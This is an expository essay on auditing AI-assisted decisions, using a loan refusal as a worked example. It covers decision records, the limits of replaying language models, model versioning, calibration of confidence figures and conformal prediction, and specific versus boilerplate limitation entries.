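An auditor can sometimes check a decision from its record without running the model. Chernov's decision artifact, part of a design called Brain API, is meant to hold the request, the policy versions, the circumstances, all the options, the chosen plan, the rejected options and the rationale. To re-derive a choice, the auditor takes the recorded options, removes those that failed the policy check, picks the highest-ranked one left and compares it with the option the system chose. This worked for all ten decisions Chernov tested. Of six audit questions, four could be answered from Chernov's record but not from an ordinary admission log, and re-derivation was one of those four.

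An auditor can easily re-derive the loan refusal this way, since 0.31 is above 0.25. That confirms that the outcome follows from the recorded score, but the auditor hasn't checked the score itself. Similarly, if Brain API had wrongly marked an option as breaking a policy, an auditor working only from the artifact would re-derive the same wrong choice. The prototype also recorded less than the design requires. It left out the circumstances, and it mentioned policy versions only in the error messages for rejected options.

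*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* ties each record to the policy clauses behind the decision. The record also holds the full chain of delegation, from the person who made the request to the agent that acted. If the system stopped an agent from emailing a customer file, an auditor could see which clause blocked the email and check the action against it again. The paper argues that this second check reproduces the decision because the algorithm has no random step. But the result also depends on what happened earlier in the session, such as whether the agent had opened a confidential document, and the paper's definition of the record has no field for this history. An auditor would have to reconstruct it from the records of earlier actions.

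Those earlier records may be missing, and the design requires that an auditor be able to tell a missing record from an action that never took place. Each record points to the ones before and after it, so an auditor who has only some of them can see where others are missing. The auditor can then set an outer limit on what the agent might have done, and narrow it as more records turn up. In 1,000 synthetic workflows, the paper's software never set this limit too narrowly.

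*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) uses a much weaker test. Its framework for robots is also called TRACE but is unrelated to the TRACE record for AI agents. It counts a decision as reconstructable if the log contains the action, the alternatives and a rationale, regardless of their content. In one example, the robot's rationale for stopping was "Pedestrian detected at 1.5m with collision risk 0.70", but "stopped for safety" would have scored just as well.

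Temel reports that 98.1% of 500 simulated decision cycles passed. Temel programmed the simulation to cut off about 2% of rationales and, in about 2.5% of cases, to time out before finding what would have made the robot act differently, so the score largely reflects those settings. The paper also counts 23 of the 500 cycles as failures, which would make the pass rate 95.4%.

Brandes tested a structural check on 164 synthetic records, each with one deliberate defect. The check rejected all 51 records that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113, including 60 with a blank field where the answer to one of the ten questions should have been. Brandes designed the defects, so the proportions mean little, but the result does show that a company can get a high completeness score even when answers are blank.

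### Why replay often fails for language models

If the lender keeps its scoring model, an auditor can get 0.31 again years later. Language models are harder to replay, partly because of how they choose words. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software then picks one. With most settings the pick is random, weighted by the probabilities. At a temperature of 0 the software always takes the most probable token, while a fixed seed makes random picks repeatable. But as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed controls only the picks, not the arithmetic behind the probabilities.

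That arithmetic can vary because computers round numbers, which makes the order of addition matter. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, but (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. This usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then continues from a different token.

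*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this variation across several models and processors. It was significant for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1. If an approval or refusal depends on a single token, the decision may therefore be hardest to replay when neither outcome was strongly favoured.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a small test in which Qwen3-8B received one fixed prompt at temperature 0, first alone and then in four different batches. The output matched the original in three of the batches, but in a batch of eight identical prompts it first differed at the 58th token. The test shows that batching can change an answer, but not how often it does.

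When a request begins with text that the server has already processed, the server usually reuses its earlier calculations. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured how often this reuse changes the result. The study ran 80 multi-step tasks, one request at a time, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed. With reuse turned off, repeated runs matched exactly in all ten configurations. With reuse turned on, the model Qwen2.5-7B departed from the fully recomputed run in 37.4% of tasks, and a version with its weights compressed to four bits did so in 82.5%. An auditor could have the prompt, the seed and every setting and still fail to repeat the run, because the state of the server's memory is not part of the request.

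In a separate test on school mathematics, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, but overall accuracy did not detectably change. A company that monitors only average accuracy would miss these changes.

Current commercial models also vary between runs. Khatchadourian gave GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 synthetic financial cases three times each and measured what share of runs matched the most common result for each case:

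| What the runs had in common | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tool names, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tool names, arguments and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

With three runs, the lowest possible figure is 33.3%, so the full paths had little in common. The study used the providers' default sampling settings, so it cannot separate random choice from the other causes.

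Providers could remove the numerical differences. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the key calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, and got identical output from Qwen3-8B in 1,000 runs. This reduced throughput, the amount of work a server completes in a given time, by about 61.5%. Few providers are likely to accept that for all their traffic, though a bank might accept it for a small number of important decisions.

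### Silent updates and retired models

Even if the arithmetic is identical, an auditor can't retrace a decision by rerunning it after the provider has replaced the model. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) distinguishes an alias, such as gpt-4o, from a fixed snapshot, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. A provider can move an alias to a newer model without any change in the customer's code, so a record that contains only the alias doesn't establish which model ran.

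Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, checked the public documentation of nine model providers. All nine offered versioned names, but only two published a list of which snapshot each alias currently pointed to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one described in the provider's safety documents. The name deepseek-chat stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases. A lender that had recorded only that name would need the exact date of each decision and the provider's release notes to work out which model had made it.

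A snapshot name is much better, but it may not identify every part of the system. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that providers also change safety policies and serving infrastructure behind an unchanged address. The lender can record the name the provider returned with each answer, but that name is still the provider's own statement about what it ran.

Providers also retire models. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. An auditor may find a retired model on another host, but the copy may behave differently. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters that OpenAI's own service lacks. Only one of seven hosts disclosed the numerical precision at which it ran each model.

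One host in the study, Replicate, identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so a company that had recorded the hash could later call the same version. For models with public weights, a lender could do something similar by storing its own copy of the weights and the software that runs them.

### What an auditor can establish without a replay

When nobody can run the original model, the auditor can take its saved answer as given and check the rest of the decision process. A good record contains the prompt, the documents and tool results the model received, and the exact text it returned. Ordinary code usually processes that text, so the auditor can rerun the parser, the threshold check and any permission checks.

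*Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this approach on a system of AI agents that develops trading strategies. The replay reran the validation and the tests on historical data but reused the saved proposal from a component called the Judge. It reproduced the final authorisation in all 44 recorded runs.

This result depended on how the files were organized. A language model acting as auditor also received the same files without the links between them or the grouping by stage of work. With the same number of lookups, it found 43.2% of the evidence and could not replay any of the 44 decisions. A company could keep every file and still fail an audit if nobody can tell which files belong to which decision.

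If the model is still available, the auditor can rerun it on saved tool results, which Khatchadourian calls a controlled replay. In a live rerun, the agent calls its tools again and may get different data, so a different decision could come from the data or from the agent. A controlled replay avoids this problem, but the agent may request data that the original run never requested, and the auditor needs a rule in advance for handling such requests.

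Suppose the lender had used a language model to read the applicant's letter about a missed payment. An auditor could tell from the record which letter the model was given, that its output was "not a sufficient reason", and that the rule then led to a refusal. The auditor could not tell from a single run whether the model would usually give that output. To find out, the lender would have to run the same letter through the model many times before the provider withdrew the model, and keep the results.

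## The confidence field

Suppose the lender does run that letter through the model ten times, and nine of the runs return "not a sufficient reason". Its software could then enter 0.9 in the confidence field. But 0.9 could also be a model's estimate that the applicant will default, the rate at which reviewers uphold similar refusals, or an officer's opinion of the credit file. An auditor who finds a bare 0.9 in the loan summary cannot tell which it is, and each would need a different check:

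| Possible meaning | What 0.9 would claim about the loan | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the predicted event | The applicant has a 90% chance of defaulting | Repayment results for many borrowers with the same score |
| Probability that the decision is right under the policy | Nine in ten refusals like this one are correct | Independent review of a sample of refusals |
| Quality of the evidence | The credit file is recent, complete and reliable | Inspection of the file |
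| Agreement between reruns | Nine runs in ten gave the same output | The saved outputs |

These figures can differ widely for a single loan. Suppose the model estimates the risk of default at 0.31, and the policy is to refuse any loan with a score above 0.25. The refusal is then certainly right under the policy, and reruns of the stored model all give the same result. The evidence may still be poor, because the credit file could be months out of date.

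For agents, it also matters whether the confidence value refers to one step or the whole task. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, points out that earlier training methods targeted confidence that the current step or answer was correct. An agent can take a series of sensible steps and still fail, so a lending agent's 0.9 confidence that it fetched the right file is no evidence that it handled the application correctly.

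### A precedent from intelligence analysis

*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires intelligence analysts to separate the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the basis for that judgement. They express likelihood in fixed terms with percentages attached, such as "unlikely" for 20–45% and "very likely" for 80–95%. Confidence depends on the logic and evidence behind the judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

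Under this rule, the loan summary would need two statements, such as "Default is unlikely (31%)" and "Confidence in this estimate is moderate, because the credit file is three months old." Unlike a bare 0.9, the first statement would also show that the lender refused someone who would probably have repaid. That may be a reasonable policy, since one default can cost more than several good loans earn.

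The agencies have struggled to apply the distinction. In a paper written in 2019, the National Intelligence University attributed this to the 2007 version of the directive never having defined confidence levels (NIU, 2024). Agencies then set different criteria, and the 2015 rule on separate sentences did not end the confusion. Most products seemed to default to "moderate". A lender could avoid some of this by defining its levels in advance, for example reserving "high" for a complete credit file less than 30 days old. Known gaps in the data belong in the limitations field.

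The two judgements are also not fully independent. The NIU paper calls it nonsensical to predict that an invasion is almost certain and then express low confidence in the prediction. An auditor can use this as a quick consistency check. For example, a default risk of 0.98 with a low evidence rating needs an explanation.

### What the field should contain

An auditor can check a confidence figure if the field has six parts. In the example below, the lender's policy also requires the officer to check the credit file for errors, so a reviewer could overturn a refusal even when the score is above the cut-off. All the figures are invented.

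| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposition | An independent reviewer applying version 3 of the credit policy would also refuse this application |
| Number and range | 0.90 (0.87 to 0.93) |
| How the lender produced it | Share of comparable past refusals that reviewers upheld |
| Calibration check | 360 of 400 randomly chosen refusals from January to March 2026 upheld; check completed on 30 April 2026 |
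| Group covered | Applicants with at least twelve months of credit history |
| Review threshold | Below 0.80, a second officer reviews the file before the lender refuses |

The proposition should be a claim that could be false, with a stated way to check it. "The system is confident" does not qualify. The range depends on the sample size. With 40 reviewed cases instead of 400, it would widen to about 0.77 to 0.96.

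Some medical researchers already build a confidence figure this way. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) describes a system in which a language model classifies changes in patients' treatment. The system calculates its confidence in each classification from how often clinicians have upheld comparable ones, and updates that figure as they complete more reviews.

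The date matters because a check on one version of a model may not hold for the next. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes a record that stores an agent's verdict and confidence along with the versions of its model and prompt. A company could then check how often experts disagree with verdicts whose confidence is below 0.7, and whether that rate changed after an update.

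The group matters because a confidence score can be accurate for one population and badly wrong for another. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, used language models to estimate whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in 200 cases. Half of these cases involved a violation, compared with 89.8% of the training cases. When Saka used formulas that assumed the 89.8% rate to combine the scores for individual paragraphs, Claude Opus 4.8 had a calibration error of 0.457. A plain average of the same scores reduced the error to 0.160. A lender that moved its model from existing customers to first-time borrowers could make the same mistake.

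### How systems produce the number

A scoring model's output may be consistently too high or too low. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists three common corrections, all of which need past cases with known outcomes. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts scores into observed frequencies. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw outputs by a constant, which makes all its probabilities more or less extreme. Histogram binning sorts past cases into score bands and replaces each score with the observed frequency in its band. If 40% of borrowers who scored around 0.31 defaulted, binning would turn 0.31 into 0.40.

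Software can read the probabilities a language model assigned to the tokens in its answer, if the provider makes them available. These probabilities can mislead when the model writes a chain of thought first. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that answer-token probabilities had an average calibration error of 0.36 on questions that require facts from several passages. The paper explains that the model has usually committed to an answer by the end of its reasoning, so the answer tokens are highly probable whether or not the answer is right.

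It is easier to ask the model how sure it is. Any model can answer with a number or a word such as "high", but the replies tend to cluster at high values. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten answers per mathematics question from three open models. Fewer than 5% of the answers came with a confidence below 0.5, and the confidence stated for wrong answers also clustered at high values.

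Another method is to run the model several times and count how often the answers agree. This takes more computing and measures consistency, which an auditor should not confuse with correctness. Different models can also agree on a wrong answer. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three models to predict whether coding agents would complete 100 tasks. All three made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

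### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible outcomes instead of a single probability. Suppose a lender has 99 past loans with known outcomes that it did not use to train the model. For each loan, it computes a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so a high score means the model gave that outcome a low probability. To get sets that contain the true outcome at least 90% of the time, the lender uses the 90th smallest score as its limit. In general, for n past cases and a permitted error rate α, the limit is the kth smallest score, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.

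A new applicant's set contains every outcome whose result is no higher than the limit. If the limit is 0.72, the set for an applicant with a default risk of 0.31 contains both outcomes, because "repays" has a result of 0.31 and "defaults" has a result of 0.69. The lender cannot rule out either outcome at the 90% level.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the past cases and the new one is equally likely. The new case is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling within the first 90. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but more of its sets will contain both outcomes.

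In Saka's tests on the court cases, sets with a 90% target contained the true outcome 91.3% of the time with Claude Opus 4.8 and 92.1% with GPT-5.5. But the 90% guarantee is an average over all cases. If 50 of 100 sets contain both outcomes, those 50 cannot be wrong. The other 50 could then include ten errors without breaking the guarantee, so a set with one outcome might be right only 80% of the time. An auditor should ask for the error rate among single-outcome sets, since a company is most likely to automate those cases.

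### Measuring calibration

Calibration measures compare stated confidence with results. For N decisions, let pᵢ be the stated confidence in decision i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the decision turned out right and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the average squared difference:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts decisions into bands of similar confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9. For each band b, it compares the average confidence with the share that turned out right, then weights the difference by the number of decisions n_b in the band:

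ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |average confidence in b − share right in b|

Lower is better for both, and 0 is perfect.

Suppose an auditor finds 200 loan summaries with a confidence of 0.9, and an independent review upholds 150 of the decisions. The share upheld is 0.75, so the calibration error is 0.15. The 150 upheld decisions each add (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the Brier total, and the 50 overturned ones each add (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The Brier score is therefore (1.5 + 40.5)/200 = 0.21. If the confidence had been 0.75 in every summary, the score would have been 0.1875. The difference, 0.0225, is the square of the calibration error.

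A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the true rate were 90%, reviewers would uphold about 180 of the 200 decisions, give or take eight or nine. If the auditor had only 20 summaries and reviewers upheld 15 of the decisions, the gap would still be 15 points, but the auditor's case would be weaker, because a system with a true rate of 90% would do that badly about 4% of the time.

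Changing every entry to 0.75 would remove the calibration error but wouldn't help anyone find the 50 wrong decisions. Wang and colleagues note that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy has an ECE of zero but gives right and wrong answers the same score. Suppose reviewers upheld 95 of 100 refusals for applicants with long credit histories and 55 of 100 for those with short ones. Entries of 0.95 for the first group and 0.55 for the second would also have no calibration error, but the Brier score would fall to 0.1475, and the lender would know which refusals to look at again.

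Researchers often measure this ability to rank cases with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. An auditor needs both kinds of measure, because a system can do well on one and badly on the other.

### How well calibrated current models are

In August 2025, the leaderboard for Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 very hard questions, showed calibration errors from 34 to 89 percentage points. The organisers had chosen questions that leading models got wrong, which makes overconfidence look worse than it would on routine work.

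Some newer models do much better on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them impossible to answer without inside knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier score, 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence.

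Longer tasks give much worse results. Kaddour and colleagues had coding agents attempt 100 software tasks, then asked the same models to review the finished work and estimate the chance that it was correct. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chances of resolving open conjectures in geometry before it tried:

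| Model | Task | Average stated chance | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | Software tasks | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Software tasks | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Software tasks | 61% | 27% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 87 open conjectures | 62% | 10% |

The conjecture result probably overstates the problem. The model chose conjectures that it rated at 50% or better, and such a list tends to include the ones it overrated. Its estimates were still useful for ranking, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70.

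The wording of the prompt also changes the confidence figure. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing model to look for bugs, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2 Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. In one case, the estimate for the same faulty patch dropped from 85% to 25%. A summary should therefore identify the prompt that produced its confidence figure. Platt scaling of the GPT model's ordinary estimates reduced the error much more, to 0.01. But those estimates had an AUROC of only 0.58, so the corrected figures could do little to separate good patches from bad ones.

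None of these tests involved loans or other decisions about people. They are good evidence that an auditor should check a language model's stated confidence before accepting it, but they don't measure the error in a particular lender's system.

### Training models to state better numbers

Standard training on questions with known answers gives a model the same reward for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer. Damani and colleagues changed the reward to y − (q − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected value of the penalty (q − y)² is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when q equals p, so exaggerating confidence lowers the expected reward.

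On the type of question used in training, the calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after standard training, and accuracy was almost unchanged. On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.46. Most of the improvement therefore carried over to unfamiliar questions, though the error was still about seven times as large as on the type used in training.

Wang and colleagues found that errors remain partly because this kind of training adjusts only the confidence values a model produces, and most models rarely produce low ones. They therefore trained the model first on examples spread across the whole confidence range. This reduced the error from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics, the subject of the training, and from 0.31 to 0.18 on general questions. In *ReFIne*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) also used a Brier-type reward, and trained models to add a short assessment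 of their own reasoning and a confidence score from 0 to 10.

Hathidara trained an agent using the success or failure of whole tasks and reduced its calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 in a simulated household. The agent mainly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, and was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A confidence figure from such an agent may therefore describe the type of application better than the decision being audited.

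Most of these experiments used small open models, and a lender that buys a model trained this way would still have to test it. *Our Own Jev* (2026), which describes models for high-volume decisions such as eligibility, advises companies to measure calibration again on their own cases.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

The lender has repayment results only for people it approved, mostly those with a risk of 0.25 or below, so it cannot check the model's estimates for applicants at 0.31. Conformal prediction does not solve this problem, because applicants above the cut-off are not exchangeable with past borrowers below it. Employers that reject candidates and banks that block payments have the same problem.

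The lender could approve a small random sample of applicants just above the cut-off and see how many repay. This would provide real evidence, but the lender would have to accept some losses and could reasonably decline to extend the test to very risky applicants. It could also check whether refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere repaid, though their loan terms may have been different and they may not be typical of everyone the lender refused.

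Independent reviewers can check whether a refusal was right under the policy without repayment results. They should not see the original decision or its confidence, and the lender should choose the cases at random. If it selected only refusals that drew complaints, the share upheld would not represent refusals in general. Even if the reviewers upheld every refusal, that would not show that the applicants would have defaulted, because the policy itself could be too strict.

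The lender will not know the full outcome of a five-year loan approved in 2026 until 2031, when it may be using a different model. If it checks after one year and counts every loan without a default as repaid, it will underestimate the risk. A better proposition for an early check is one the lender can settle after a year, such as "the borrower will miss three payments in the first twelve months".

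Solozobov proposes watching for changes that can be detected without outcome data, such as shifts in the inputs or in how often reviewers override the system. A sudden change could mean that the lender's last calibration check no longer applies, but it would not give the lender a new error rate. If no check is possible, the field should read "not calibrated" and give the reason. The lender could still record the number of reruns that agreed, as long as it labelled the figure as such.

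### What the number is good for without reasons

A valid objection to the confidence field is that the number doesn't explain the decision, so it cannot replace the rationale field. An applicant who receives a well-calibrated 0.9 still doesn't know that the debt ratio mattered, and the lender has not met its duty under the GDPR to explain the principles it applied. A precise figure may even make a weak reason look stronger.

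The confidence field is mainly useful for deciding which cases people should review. In *MedJev* (2026), a model that classifies medical images was right on 62.33% of all cases but on 92.67% of the 14.4% in which it was most confident, so a clinic could refer the rest to a clinician. *Pinocchio* (2026) simulated a similar arrangement for medical questions. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, the system answered 27% of the questions without review and got 4.1% of those wrong. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would have let it answer 43%. Neither simulation shows what would happen with real patients, but both show that setting a threshold means balancing errors against reviewers' workload, and somebody at the company should have to approve that choice.

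Saka, who works for a legal AI company, reports that a tuned system was right on 96.8% of the court cases it cleared without review. The cases it cleared but got wrong made up 0.5% of all cases, which implies that it cleared only about one case in six. A company that quotes the accuracy should also report the share of cases the system cleared.

An auditor can check whether the lender followed its confidence threshold without knowing the reasons for a decision. If the lender's rule requires a second officer below 0.80 and a summary shows 0.72 with no second review, the lender has broken its rule. The auditor should also check whether the confidence numbers are too high for the rule to work. In the worked case, all 200 summaries showed 0.9, so none triggered a second review and the 50 wrong decisions took effect. If the entries had matched the true accuracy of 0.75, all 200 files would have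 gone to a second officer.

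## The limitations field

The only limitation the loan summary lists, "The model may be less accurate for some applicants", describes the model in general. An auditor examining one refusal also needs to know what was missing or wrong in that case.

A system-wide limit applies to every decision a system makes. Examples are a group for which the model is less accurate, a use that nobody has tested, and the date on which the training data ends. A case limit is a gap in the evidence for one decision. For a loan, case limits could include:

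| Case limit | Example | How the lender could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing document | No payslip for the last month | A checklist of required documents |
| Stale record | A credit file three months old | Comparing the file's date with the decision date |
| Input unlike the training data | An income twice the highest in the training data | A range check |
| Unresolved conflict | The credit file shows a debt that the applicant reports as repaid | Comparing the file with the application form |
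| Check not run | The employer lookup timed out | An error entry in the log |

### Why case limits matter more in a single decision

Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 applications and 100 of the refusals are wrong. If every summary contains the sentence about "some applicants", 10% of the summaries with that sentence belong to wrong refusals, which is the same as the overall error rate. Now suppose that 80 of the summaries also record a credit file more than 60 days old, and that 32 of those refusals are wrong. The error rate among them is 40%, so an auditor has a good reason to open those 80 files first.

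A system-wide limit can explain a single wrong decision only when combined with a fact about the case. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the documentation for a language model, gives March 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff. That hardly matters if the model is reading a letter about a payment the applicant missed in 2024, but it could matter a great deal if the model is applying a benefit rule that changed in June 2026 and the new text isn't in the prompt. The useful entry would then be that the prompt lacked the new rule.

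System-wide limits matter more when an auditor asks whether the lender should have used the model at all, or why it refused so many applicants from one group. The auditor can look for these limits in the provider's documents. Each summary can link to the version in force at the time instead of repeating it.

### What each entry should contain

An entry should state what the gap was, how the lender detected it, which way it could have shifted the decision, what the lender did about it, and what would have changed the outcome. The first example below rewrites the loan summary's vague sentence so that it applies to this applicant. The second adds a limitation specific to this case that the summary left out. All the details are invented.

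| Part | Short credit history | Old credit file |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | The applicant has nine months of credit history, and the provider reports larger errors below twelve months | The file dates from 2 December 2025, 92 days before the decision, and includes a car loan that the applicant reports as repaid |
| How the lender detected it | Software compared the length of the history with the provider's instructions | Software compared the file with the decision date and the application form |
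| Likely effect | Towards refusal, because the model overestimated risk for this group in the provider's tests | Towards refusal, because the car loan raises the debt ratio |
| What the lender did | Nothing; the credit policy has no rule for short histories | Requested a new file on 3 March, but refused the loan on 4 March before it arrived |
| What would have changed the outcome | A risk estimate at least 0.06 lower; the average overestimate in the tests was 0.04 | Proof of repayment; without the car loan, the model returns 0.23, below the cut-off of 0.25 |

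The short credit history probably did not decide the case, since subtracting the average overestimate from 0.31 still leaves 0.27, although the error for this applicant could differ from the average. The old file is much more serious, because if the applicant had repaid the car loan, the lender refused someone who would have qualified under its own model and rule.

An auditor who knows how the lender detected a gap can repeat the check and see what it could have missed. The gap's likely effect on the decision is often harder to establish. An old credit file can include debts the applicant has since repaid or omit new ones, so its age alone does not show which way it pushed the decision. Here, the conflict with the application form suggests a direction. If nobody knows the direction, the entry should read "unknown".

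### How system-wide limits get lost

Much of the information about system-wide limits starts in a model card, a short document in which developers describe a model and its intended uses, test results and weaknesses. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Only 17.4% had a section on limitations. Of the cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had one, and 89.2% of those sections included a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model was not intended for production. These cards date from 2022, but *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found a similar weakness in a later sample of 100 cards, which often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth.

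Some current model cards refer readers to other cards for limitations. In the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google DeepMind warns of "general limitations of foundation models, such as hallucinations" and occasional slowness, and refers readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for more. The limitations entry in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* consists only of a reference to the Gemini 3 Flash card. Google DeepMind (2026) also refers users of Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model for controlling robots, to the 3.5 Flash card, and so indirectly to the Gemini 3 Flash card. Google DeepMind's older *Gemini 2.0 Flash* card at least named some weak areas, including causal understanding and complex logical deduction.

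System cards, the longer reports that some providers publish on a model's abilities and safety tests, can be more specific. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports that responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had worsened in some respects. It adds that changes to the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat service, largely fixed this. A company that runs the model with a different system prompt may not get the fix, so it would need to test for the weakness itself.

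The limitations field is especially useful when it states the direction in which a model tends to err. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the system card for the later Mythos 5.2, where Anthropic reports that the model overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing research. A funding body that used the model to rank proposals could check high novelty ratings for that error.

Providers also give guidance directly to deployers, which Article 13 of the EU AI Act will require for high-risk systems. Google Cloud warns business customers that Gemini models can be overconfident or misinterpret context in unusual situations that are poorly represented in the training data. To use this warning in a decision record, a lender would have to define "unusual" for its own applicants and create a test for it.

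Details can disappear when software converts documentation into a standard format. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used a tool to generate machine-readable inventories for 97,940 models on Hugging Face. Technical limitations appeared in 16.74% of the inventories and intended use in none. The missing intended uses may partly reflect how the tool extracts text, since many model cards do describe them. Nearly every inventory had a description, but only 0.22% had more than a placeholder, which a company would have missed if it checked only whether the field was filled.

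Even a complete model card does not cover the lender's cut-off, its data feeds or the rules it adds. Zhao and colleagues point out that NIST's draft guidance on AI documentation, AI 300-1, covers datasets and models but leaves systems to future work. The lender's software writes the summary from the application, the score and the rule. Unless somebody has turned the provider's warnings into checks, the software can only repeat a stock sentence in the limitations field.

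### Wording copied from case to case

Medical records show that reusing text about individual cases can lead to errors. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) found that 50.1% of the words in about 104 million clinical notes duplicated earlier notes. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) compared the copied text in 173 intensive-care notes with primary records such as test results and medication logs, and found 521 errors, with at least one in 86% of the notes. In one note, the doctor had copied "No new imaging" from a note written two days earlier, although the patient had had two scans in the past 24 hours.

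The reviewer did not check the new text, so the study does not show that copied text is less accurate. Most of the errors were omissions, such as a treatment plan that left out a drug the patient was receiving, and copying may not have caused all of them. But notes with a larger share of copied text tended to have more outdated statements. A lender that copied "no conflicts in the credit file" from one summary to the next would run the same risk.

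Companies' annual reports provide evidence of a different problem, wording that is true but uninformative. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify AI disclosures in UK annual reports. In 2025, 41.2% of reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% described a specific mechanism along with concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. Most of the others named an area of risk without these details, and only about 11% of reports that mentioned AI risk were mainly boilerplate, text that could appear unchanged in any report. The line between the categories is a matter of judgement, and one person prepared the labels used to check the classifier.

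Their scale also works for decision summaries. "The model may be less accurate for some applicants" is boilerplate. "The model may be less accurate for applicants with short credit histories" names an area but gives no details about the case. The entry on the old credit file would reach the top level because it identifies the car loan and its effect on the score.

Companies may have a legal reason to be vague. In *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2018) studied how US courts and the securities regulator, the SEC, assess companies' risk warnings. *Generic Risk Factors* (2018) quotes their finding that both were less likely to flag longer and more generic warnings as inadequate. A lender might similarly prefer a stock sentence to an entry showing that it refused a loan one day after requesting a new credit file. Investors seem to value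 detail more, as *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* found that markets reacted more strongly to annual reports with more specific warnings.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why We Need Mutual Fund Boilerplate* defends standard wording, arguing that familiar text takes less work to review and makes changes easier to notice. It reports that US mutual funds reused about 80% of their text on strategy and risk from one year to the next, and that the funds that changed their wording most also made the largest changes to their investments. An auditor could similarly compare limitation entries across thousands of summaries and read the unusual ones first. This works only if the wording changes when the facts do, so it fails when a template produces the same sentence for every applicant.

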